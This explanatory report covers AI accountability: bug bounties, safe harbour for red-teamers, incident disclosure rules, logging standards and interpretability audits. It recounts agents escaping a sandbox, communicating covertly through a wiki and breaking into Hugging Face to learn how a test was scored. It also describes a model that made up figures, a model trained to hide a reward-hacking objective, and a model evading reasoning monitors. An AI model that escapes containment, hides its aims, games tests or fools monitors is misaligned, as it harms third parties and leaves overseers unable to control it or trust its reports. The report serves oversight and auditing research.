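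The public programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions, so people who find flaws need permission before they publish them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, argues that outsiders cannot find out which reports OpenAI has accepted or why. A researcher deciding whether to spend a month on a problem has little idea how likely they are to be paid.

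### Protection for researchers outside the bounties

Many researchers study AI systems without a developer's invitation or money. Their work can break the developer's terms of service, because testing a safeguard means making requests that the terms prohibit. The developer might suspend their accounts or even sue them.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) for researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Developers would promise not to take legal action against these researchers, and a technical protection would keep them from losing their accounts. Because developers cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, the group suggested that trusted outside bodies, such as universities, could help vet people. Researchers who lost access could appeal to an independent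 reviewer.

OpenAI's Bugcrowd policy extends safe harbour to model safety research that follows its rules, though the security bounty doesn't pay for it. Researchers who accept those terms let OpenAI decide when they may publish. In computer security, people who find a flaw commonly give the company a fixed period to respond, after which they may go public. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that the AI field had no comparable norm. OpenAI only aims to give permission to publish within 90 days, so researchers don't have the same leverage.

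A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a shared system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard form and have legal protection when they sent reports. Developers would accept reports on a much wider range of problems than security bugs, and a coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned.

The centre would be useful because a flaw in one AI system often affects others. If the translation company builds its service on another developer's model and a researcher reports a problem only to the translation company, every other product built on that model may remain exposed. A jailbreak may also work on models from competing developers. At present, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT has to report it to Anthropic through HackerOne and to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, under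 two sets of rules, and other developers whose models it might affect may never hear about it.

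## Do developers disclose it when their systems go wrong?

Outside researchers can report only the flaws they find, and most of those are in released products. When a system fails during training or testing, usually only the developer's staff can see it. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers share more information about AI incidents, including through dedicated channels.

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of serious incidents. OpenAI announced one incident the day after it worked out that its own models were responsible, but said nothing publicly about another for weeks, until outsiders published what they had found.

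### Why a developer might keep quiet

A developer that publishes an incident gets all the bad publicity, while every other developer can learn from it without getting any. Brundage and colleagues thought this led companies to report mostly good news, which left the public and regulators with a skewed picture of the risks. Some developers did disclose failures, including Microsoft, which published a retrospective on Tay, a chatbot it withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post abuse.

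Avin and colleagues called this a classic collective action problem, made worse because a developer cannot be sure that its competitors will report their own incidents. Suppose nine developers each have one incident. Reporting it costs a developer 10 in lost business and saves each of the other eight 2, because they avoid the same mistake. If all nine report, each saves 16 and loses 10, so it is 6 better off than if nobody had reported. But a developer that stays silent while the others report saves 16 and loses nothing.

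Anonymity would help by reducing what a developer loses by reporting. If that loss fell from 10 to 1, a developer that reported would end up with 15. Silence would still be worth 16, so some developers might not report. To make reporting the better choice, someone would have to reward it or penalise silence.

Aviation offers a reward for reporting problems. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding them to a database. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to confide in. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify for this protection.

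Brundage and colleagues looked mainly to cybersecurity and the nuclear industry, where they considered incident sharing more mature. In cybersecurity, companies in the same industry often belong to a centre through which they warn each other about attacks, because a criminal who has robbed one bank may try the same method on another.

### The reporting system proposed in 2020

Brundage and colleagues wanted a trusted, neutral third party to sign a non-disclosure agreement with each developer, collect its reports and anonymise them. This body or another one would run an online database, with encryption and passwords to protect private reports. Researchers would look for patterns in the entries. Someone would also have to publicise the database to developers.

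Suppose the translation company finds that its system has inserted a sentence from one customer's contract into another customer's letter. It could tell the third party how this happened and how it fixed the fault. Other translation companies could then check their own systems without learning which competitor made the mistake.

Anonymity works less well for frontier developers because there are so few of them. If a report described an unusually capable model escaping from a cybersecurity test, people in the industry could probably guess whose model it was. Anonymous reports may make the whole industry safer, but they do little for a customer who wants to check one developer's safety claims, because that customer needs to know which incidents were the developer's.

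Reports that name the developer may still be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues said that regular sharing could show that a developer finds and admits to some incidents, but that other mechanisms would be needed to show that it had shared them all. They also wanted developers to announce their procedures for sharing incidents and follow them routinely, instead of deciding case by case.

### Public databases

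The Partnership on AI had started the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, before the 2020 report came out. Sean McGregor introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), with aviation as his model. He argued that companies were repeating each other's mistakes because nobody kept a collective record of them. The database held more than 1,000 reports at the time.

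An entry usually begins when someone submits a link to a news article. Editors decide whether the article describes harm, or a near miss, involving an AI system, and whether the incident is new or already in the database. A single incident may therefore have dozens of reports attached. By 2026, the database listed more than 1,300 incidents.

In 2021, Avin and colleagues described the database as drawing on public sources and reports from developers, but most of its entries rest on press coverage. The total therefore depends heavily on what journalists notice and report. If they covered 1% of incidents one year and 2% the next, the number of new entries would double even if AI systems had become no more dangerous. No one can calculate a failure rate from the database either, because it does not record how often people used the same systems without trouble.

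The collection is more useful for showing how systems fail. Georgetown's CSET, for instance, used it to sort incidents into failures of specification, robustness and assurance. Broadly, a specification failure means the system pursues the wrong goal, a robustness failure means it cannot cope with unfamiliar conditions, and an assurance failure means people cannot adequately monitor or control it. Developers can look through such cases for mistakes they might be about to make.

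The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories. It distinguishes incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where harm is plausible. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes that attack as an incident. Another entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), classes OpenAI's own warning about its future models as a hazard. A company that speaks openly about risks can therefore have more entries than one that says nothing.

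### Private sharing between developers

Frontier developers also have a private channel. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in frontier models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. The forum's main concerns were attacks on computer systems and weapons that could cause mass casualties.

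This arrangement avoids much of the harm that reporting can do to a company's reputation, because a member can warn its competitors without alarming its customers. It also gives members a reason to contribute, since the others may stop sharing information with a company that never shares its own. But competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, and the forum is an industry body, not the neutral third party that Brundage and colleagues had in mind. Outsiders cannot tell how often members use the channel or whether it has prevented any harm.

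### Legal duties to report

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues thought that experience with voluntary sharing might eventually inform government efforts to require it. Legislators have since moved ahead with their own requirements.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
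| EU code of practice, for signatories | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | Same as for the Act | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | Yes, since January 2026 |
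| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | The state government | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The code's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of the incident, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. A developer may therefore have to file a first report before it fully understands what happened. OpenAI has signed the whole code. Meta declined to sign it, but the Act's more general duty still applies to Meta's models if they pose systemic risk.

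None of these rules gives the public a prompt account of an incident. Under the European code, developers report to officials. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a summary every year from 2027, without identifying which company had which incident. Until the first summary appears, Californians have no official count of reported incidents.

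The definitions are also narrow. Besides incidents that kill or injure people, SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether this covers a model that breaks out of a cybersecurity test to cheat.

In Europe, the Act regulates models that developers put on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, pointed out that it may not cover the model that OpenAI chiefly blamed for its most serious incident, because the company used that model only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was publicly available, so OpenAI may have been required to report the incident anyway. But the exclusion could matter a great deal if companies use their most capable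 models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The AI agents were supposed to work in a sandbox with no internet access, but they exploited an unknown flaw in a supporting program and got out. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them do well in the test.

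OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

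If OpenAI learned of the incident on 20 July, it disclosed the incident very quickly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company some credit for this in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, but noted that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities.

The technical report also lists signs that OpenAI's staff had seen much earlier:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
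- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents' activity during the cybersecurity test. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shut it down. They told the maker of the software about the flaw on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day.

According to the report, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' message board, or its significance, when the service was shut down. OpenAI conceded that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents needed only about 13 hours for much of the attack, so there was little time to stop it.

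Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relayed a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives months earlier that they were worried about how OpenAI monitored its models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule.

When a developer "knew" about an incident depends on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI told the public one day after its investigators found the connection between its agents and Hugging Face, but eight weeks after a team first saw agents reaching the internet. In a case like this, a legal deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident could shift by almost eight weeks, depending on which date a regulator chose.

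### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack.

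The investigators' explanation also differed from OpenAI's. In July, OpenAI had said the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The difference matters to other developers because hiding the answers might not prevent a similar attack if agents are mainly trying to learn how the test is scored.

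Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report included almost no direct quotes from the models' reasoning, whereas METR's report did include them. Readers of METR's report could therefore examine some of the evidence for its conclusions.

This is probably the best example so far of outsiders checking a developer's account of an incident. But OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, and it did so after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The investigators were also looking into one known incident, which is much easier than finding out whether there were others.

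### Other incidents in 2026

Several other cases became known over the following weeks. The table gives the date of the earliest known sign or discovery of each case, which is not always when the company's leaders found out.

| Incident | First sign or discovery | When the developer told others | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Late May for the agents' escape; 20 July for the link to Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
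| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | The breaches dated back to April | The public on 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages | Leaders knew weeks before it became public, according to Reuters | The public on 5 September | Outside researchers, on 4 September |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site | The activity began by 13 May | Part of it in the August report; Hugging Face, privately, about the rest | OpenAI for part of it; an outside researcher for the rest |
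| Six cases of unexpected behaviour by OpenAI's models | Between 25 May and 9 August | The public on 16 September | OpenAI |

Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests, and that a malicious software package made by one model ran on 15 systems. Models from both companies had therefore reached systems meant to be off limits that spring, although OpenAI's did so during training and other research, before the cybersecurity test that led to the July attack. If either company had recognised the problem in April or May and warned the other, both might have checked their sandboxes before July. Brundage and colleagues expected incident sharing to bring this sort of benefit.

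In early August, OpenAI also disclosed that its models had gone beyond their intended limits in tests run by outsiders. One test involved the UK AI Security Institute. In another, run by the security company Irregular, the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model then attacked. Outside evaluators can cause incidents as well as discover them, and a rule that applies only to developers may not cover the incidents evaluators cause.

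The clearest case of a company knowing about an incident and not telling the public involves DSEwiki, a German wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found about 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers pieced together deleted pages from the site's editing history. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the agents had used the site as a message board, much as other agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

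OpenAI said it had put the two incidents in different categories. It handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, for which companies have established procedures. It regarded the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted in ways its developers did not intend. The company said in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in publications such as system cards.

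This distinction makes some sense, since the wiki's owners suffered nothing like the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it does not justify the silence. An early account of agents using a public website to communicate could have helped other developers look for the same behaviour, even if it had done no serious harm. The Next Web noted that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into any of the European code's categories either, so OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it.

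OpenAI did not always know what its agents had done. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes malicious activity on RubyGems, a library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees did not learn that its agents were responsible until the Nightingale Collective found the evidence. The story also reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered the earlier probing of Hugging Face. OpenAI had described part of that activity in its August report, but researchers thought the evidence showed more than that.

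### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, 11 days after it acknowledged the wiki incident, OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Any employee can now flag a case and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff make the decision. Each published report should explain what happened, what harm it caused and how the company discovered it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

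In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked developers to announce their procedures and share incidents routinely, and OpenAI's framework is close to what they wanted. Going by the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI published the newest of its first six cases 38 days after discovering it and the oldest ones after 114 days. In one of the older cases, a model used someone's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it wanted and made some up. OpenAI now intends to publish such reports sooner, even before it has fully fixed the problem.

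OpenAI had shown some willingness to disclose such problems before the wiki became public. In July, it reported that an unreleased model had repeatedly got round its restrictions during internal use, and that the company had taken the model offline while it built new safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, called the disclosure candid and reported that OpenAI had kept it off its official social media account for fear that people would see it as hype. Admitting that a model is hard to control can also sound like advertising its capabilities, which may make readers less inclined to believe the admission.

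### Incidents that nobody discloses

These cases show that developers sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents without a legal order. They did so fastest when an obvious victim had already gone public. They were slower when the harm was small or unclear, and in several cases they did not give a full account until outsiders had investigated. OpenAI appears in most of these cases, but it did not necessarily have the most incidents. Its attack on Hugging Face gave researchers a reason to search for its agents' traces elsewhere, and it has published more about its own failures than a quieter company would.

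The cases also cannot show how many incidents remain undisclosed. If a developer's list contains 20 incidents, and outsiders searching independently find six, three of which are on the list, this would suggest that the list covers about half of all incidents, so the true total is around 40. But this method works only if outsiders are equally likely to find each incident. In 2026, outsiders found agents' posts on a public wiki and files sent to a public website. They had no comparable way to find an incident that took place entirely inside a company's network, so the estimate could be far too low.

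Developers may also fail to report some incidents because they never noticed them. OpenAI said the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*. Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident do little to solve this problem, and may even benefit a company that monitors its models poorly. An auditor could compare a developer's internal alerts with the incidents it reported, but only if the developer kept adequate records of what its systems did.

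## Can an auditor trace how an AI system was built and see inside it?

An auditor who wants to know why an AI system failed can study the records of how people built and ran it, or examine the model itself. Developers control access to both. By mid-2026, standards bodies had nearly finished an international standard for AI logs, but the European Union had postponed the law that would require logging for many systems. Researchers had shown that looking inside a model can help an auditor find a hidden problem, although methods that don't look inside often work better.

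### What a log would have to record

Brundage and colleagues wanted audit trails that could run from decisions about a system's purpose, made before anyone wrote code, through to the investigation of accidents. The table shows what an auditor might need at each stage to investigate the invented case of the translation company, whose system put one customer's text into another customer's letter.

| Stage | What the company would record | What an auditor could find out |
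|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | The system's purpose, the risks people considered and who approved it | Whether anyone had considered leaks between customers |
| Choosing data | The source and version of every dataset | Whether customers' contracts were in the training data |
| Training | The code, settings and data for each run, and the model that resulted | Which run produced the model now in use |
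| Testing | Each test, its result and the decision that followed | Whether managers released a model that had failed a test |
| Operation | The time of each request, the model version, errors and any action by staff | What the system was doing when the leak happened |

Developers could already produce many of these records in 2020. Version-control software tracks changes to code, and training programs can log their own runs. But there was no agreed standard for which records to keep or how to connect them.

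Older industries have dealt with parts of the problem. A flight data recorder captures several types of data every second, which helps investigators reconstruct what an aircraft did but not why its designers made their choices. IEC 61508, a safety standard that many industries require, including nuclear power, covers the design. Engineers must be able to trace each system safety requirement to a software requirement, then to the design that meets it and the tests that check it. If a factory robot must stop when someone comes near, an inspector can follow that rule to the code that stops the robot and to the relevant test, and can find out that a test is missing without switching the robot on.

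This is harder with machine learning, because the robot learns from examples how to recognise a person, and no engineer writes the rule. The inspector therefore also needs to trace the requirement to the training data.

Brundage and colleagues said that anyone designing an audit trail must weigh efficiency, completeness and protection against tampering. If the translation company handles ten million documents a day, each about 3,000 words and 20 kilobytes, keeping all of them for six months would take about 36 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. But a large model can generate about a megabyte of intermediate numbers for every word it processes. Storing those numbers would take about three gigabytes per document, 150,000 times as much space as the text.

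Complete logs can also conflict with privacy. If the company has promised to delete documents within 24 hours, keeping their text in a log would break that promise. The company could instead store a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code that changes if the text does. An auditor could then confirm that a particular document had passed through the system, but could not read it to find out what went wrong.

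Fingerprints can also make tampering easier to detect. If each log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, changing an old entry breaks the chain. A company that controls the whole log could rebuild the chain after a change, so it would need to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider regularly. Even then, the auditor would know only that nobody had changed the log since the last deposit. The original entries could still be false or incomplete.

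### Standards for AI logs

In 2021, Avin and colleagues reported that no logging standards yet covered the range of AI applications, although work had begun in fields such as automated vehicles. They expected developers to record where all their training data came from and what their risk assessments had found before release.

The main international effort since then is ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging events in AI systems. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrotechnical association VDE, describes a draft in which three kinds of event would trigger logging: routine operation, automated checks on performance or safety, and intervention by people. When something goes wrong, the system should record the error, its severity, what the system tried next and whether it notified anyone. The draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require developers to use it. This makes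 the standard easier to apply to very different systems, but an auditor may have to learn a new format at each company.

The draft would let third parties have logs only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely, keep them confidential and delete them when no longer needed. These conditions are sensible for private data, but they give an auditor no way to obtain logs from a developer that refuses permission.

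A European standard, EN 18229-1, refers to the international one and should help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that neither standard was finished. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one had reached the enquiry stage.

Standards bodies are therefore largely doing what the 2020 report recommended. Brundage and colleagues asked them to publish audit-trail standards free of charge so that as many people as possible could use them, but DIN, Germany's standards body, listed the December 2025 draft from €105.20. That price is trivial for a large developer but might be a burden for a student or a small civil society group that wanted to check a developer's logs against the standard.

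### What European law will require

The AI Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a category based largely on what a system is for. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*.

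The Act requires remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, to log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. If police stopped the wrong person, an investigator could use the log to find the image that caused the mistake and the officer who approved the match. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act does not say exactly what data other high-risk systems must record. Developers have to work it out from the system's purpose and risks.

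Most of the required history of how a system was built will come from technical documentation, not automatic logs. According to a recital published by the European Commission, this documentation should cover the algorithms, the data, and the processes for training, testing and validation. The appliedAI Institute also connects Article 12 with good engineering practice during development, such as giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier so that the model's development can be reconstructed later. Records made this way would give an auditor a trail to follow, whereas a developer that wrote its documentation afterwards could leave out unflattering details.

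None of these duties has taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first were due.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
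| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. The logging standards were unfinished, so companies would have had to comply without them. The extra time may lead to better logs, but for at least another 16 months, people whom a hiring or credit system treats unfairly may have no log to help them prove it.

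The law will also leave large gaps after it takes effect. An ordinary translation service or coding assistant would probably not count as high-risk. And the two logging articles do not give customers or independent auditors a right to read the logs, although authorities can request them under another part of the Act.

### Records of what AI agents do

Logs matter more when a model acts on its own, because it may take hundreds of steps between a person's instruction and the result. A useful record would include the instructions, each command the model ran, each file or website it used, and what came back. Investigators call this sequence a trajectory.

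In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that it monitors the full trajectories of Astra and similar models in its internal work, including their written reasoning. OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools. Its guidelines for frontier training recommend tamper-proof records.

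The overview does not say how long OpenAI keeps these records or whether outside auditors may read them. METR and Redwood Research saw some records from earlier models when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but only because OpenAI invited them. An auditor who needs an invitation can't use the records to look for incidents the developer would rather not discuss.

### Two tests for an explanation

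A log may show that the translation system used "he" for a doctor, but not why. Interpretability researchers try to find out why. Brundage and colleagues noted that researchers did not agree on what interpretability meant, partly because people want different things from it. Someone refused a bank loan may want to know what to change before applying again, while a regulator may care more about how the model treats all applicants.

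They suggested that a good explanation should be useful, giving the reader enough insight into how the model reached its answer, and faithful, accurately reflecting what the model did. An explanation can easily be one without the other. For example, a tool might report that the translation system chose "he" because of a word ending in the original sentence. A translator may find this clear, but if someone changes the ending and the system still writes "he" every time, the explanation is probably wrong.

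Researchers can test usefulness by asking people what they understood. Faithfulness is harder to test because usually nobody knows what the model is really doing, which is why they need the tool. Brundage and colleagues warned that misleading explanations could produce "unjustified trust", and said that researchers should not offer clear explanations where clarity isn't possible. A bad explanation may be worse than none, because a customer who knows that a system is a black box might be careful with it.

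"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" says that not every system needs to be interpretable. A long record of good performance might be enough for some uses, and explaining a model can have drawbacks, such as revealing private data. But the paper says interpretability is likely to become a key part of audits in sensitive fields. It also suggests studying how training shapes a model, and building models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain them afterwards.

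### The hidden-objective experiment

When there is no known answer to check an audit against, researchers can create one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it.

According to VentureBeat, researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. They taught it about 52 invented biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases even when users did not want the result. The researchers then trained it to conceal this aim when people asked directly.

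Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer might, and failed despite extensive efforts. The model had taken months to make, while Marks said such audits take teams "a few days".

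Some of the teams used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into thousands of "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as chocolate or flattery. The researchers found features linked to the model's hidden objective that became active even in response to innocent questions. They also found a method that didn't require seeing the model's internals, which was to have the model write the user's next message. This sometimes revealed the objective, which the model had learned to conceal when writing as the assistant.

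The experiment is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective if they have enough access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had training data as well as weights. The sample of four teams is also very small. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

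Anthropic later repeated the exercise with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reported that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both important for success. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

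Marks told VentureBeat that a developer might one day claim that a model had no hidden goals and support the claim by letting skilled auditors search for them. The strength of that evidence would depend on how often the auditors find hidden goals that exist. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If an auditor catches 42% of such goals and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 6%.

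### Do interpretability tools help auditors?

A larger comparison had less favourable results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

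| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues a piece of raw text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The agent supplies the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The agent changes the model's internal activity to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

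Text completion, user sampling and prefilling worked this well only when a second AI model wrote a variety of prompts for them. Auditors can use these methods without examining the model's internals, but they may need more control than a developer gives its customers. The results therefore don't support limiting auditors to ordinary chat.

The five tools that used model internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were easier to audit. But the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone on models that had stronger training against confession.

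The failures correspond closely to the two tests from 2020. Models under honesty steering often gave clear but unfaithful confessions, admitting to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. In another case, sparse autoencoders correctly picked out features related to programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but this accurate evidence was not useful enough for the agent to work out what the features meant.

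The agent also had successes. In one version of a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders. Using prompts from the second model, it found the bias in 15 with each of prefilling and text completion.

How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. Marks and colleagues also used documents, so their teams may have had an easier task than auditors looking for a goal that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledged that planted behaviours might be unusually easy to find. Their main results also come from a single base model and an AI investigator, and a skilled person might use the same tools better.

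### Audits before release

Anthropic now uses these methods on models it intends to sell. When it audited Claude Opus 4 in 2025, one of its auditing agents found behaviours that the company reported in the model's system card. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models.

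The researchers concluded that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The claim is rightly limited to open sabotage, because they had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The AuditBench results suggest that a model that concealed its aims would be harder to catch.

Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and tests, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat their comparison. But to check what Anthropic says about a new Claude model, outside evaluators would need access to its internals or training data, which few of them get. Publishing the method lets outsiders judge whether an audit could have worked, but not whether the company carried it out properly.

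### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may leave out something that influenced its answer. The model produces this text in much the same way as it produces the answer, rather than by recording its internal calculations. Auditors may be tempted to rely on the text because it is in ordinary language and needs no special tools. It is often useful, but it is also a likely source of unjustified trust because it is not necessarily faithful.

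Monitoring a model's written reasoning can still be valuable. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, its developer has a reason to investigate, and OpenAI has said that this monitoring helped it reduce misaligned behaviour. But the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

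OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are a reason to take that warning seriously. The company said in September 2026 that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well people or programs can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

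OpenAI based these results largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not show that the model hides its intentions in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in seemingly unrelated text, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. Outsiders must take most of this on trust, although a company has little obvious reason to invent a weakness in its own safeguards.

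The change matters for audit trails because OpenAI's monitoring covers both what its agents do and the reasons they give. If a log shows that an agent opened a file, an auditor can check the entry against the file system's records. But the auditor has no comparable independent record for checking the agent's statement that it opened the file to fix a bug. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading chains of thought.

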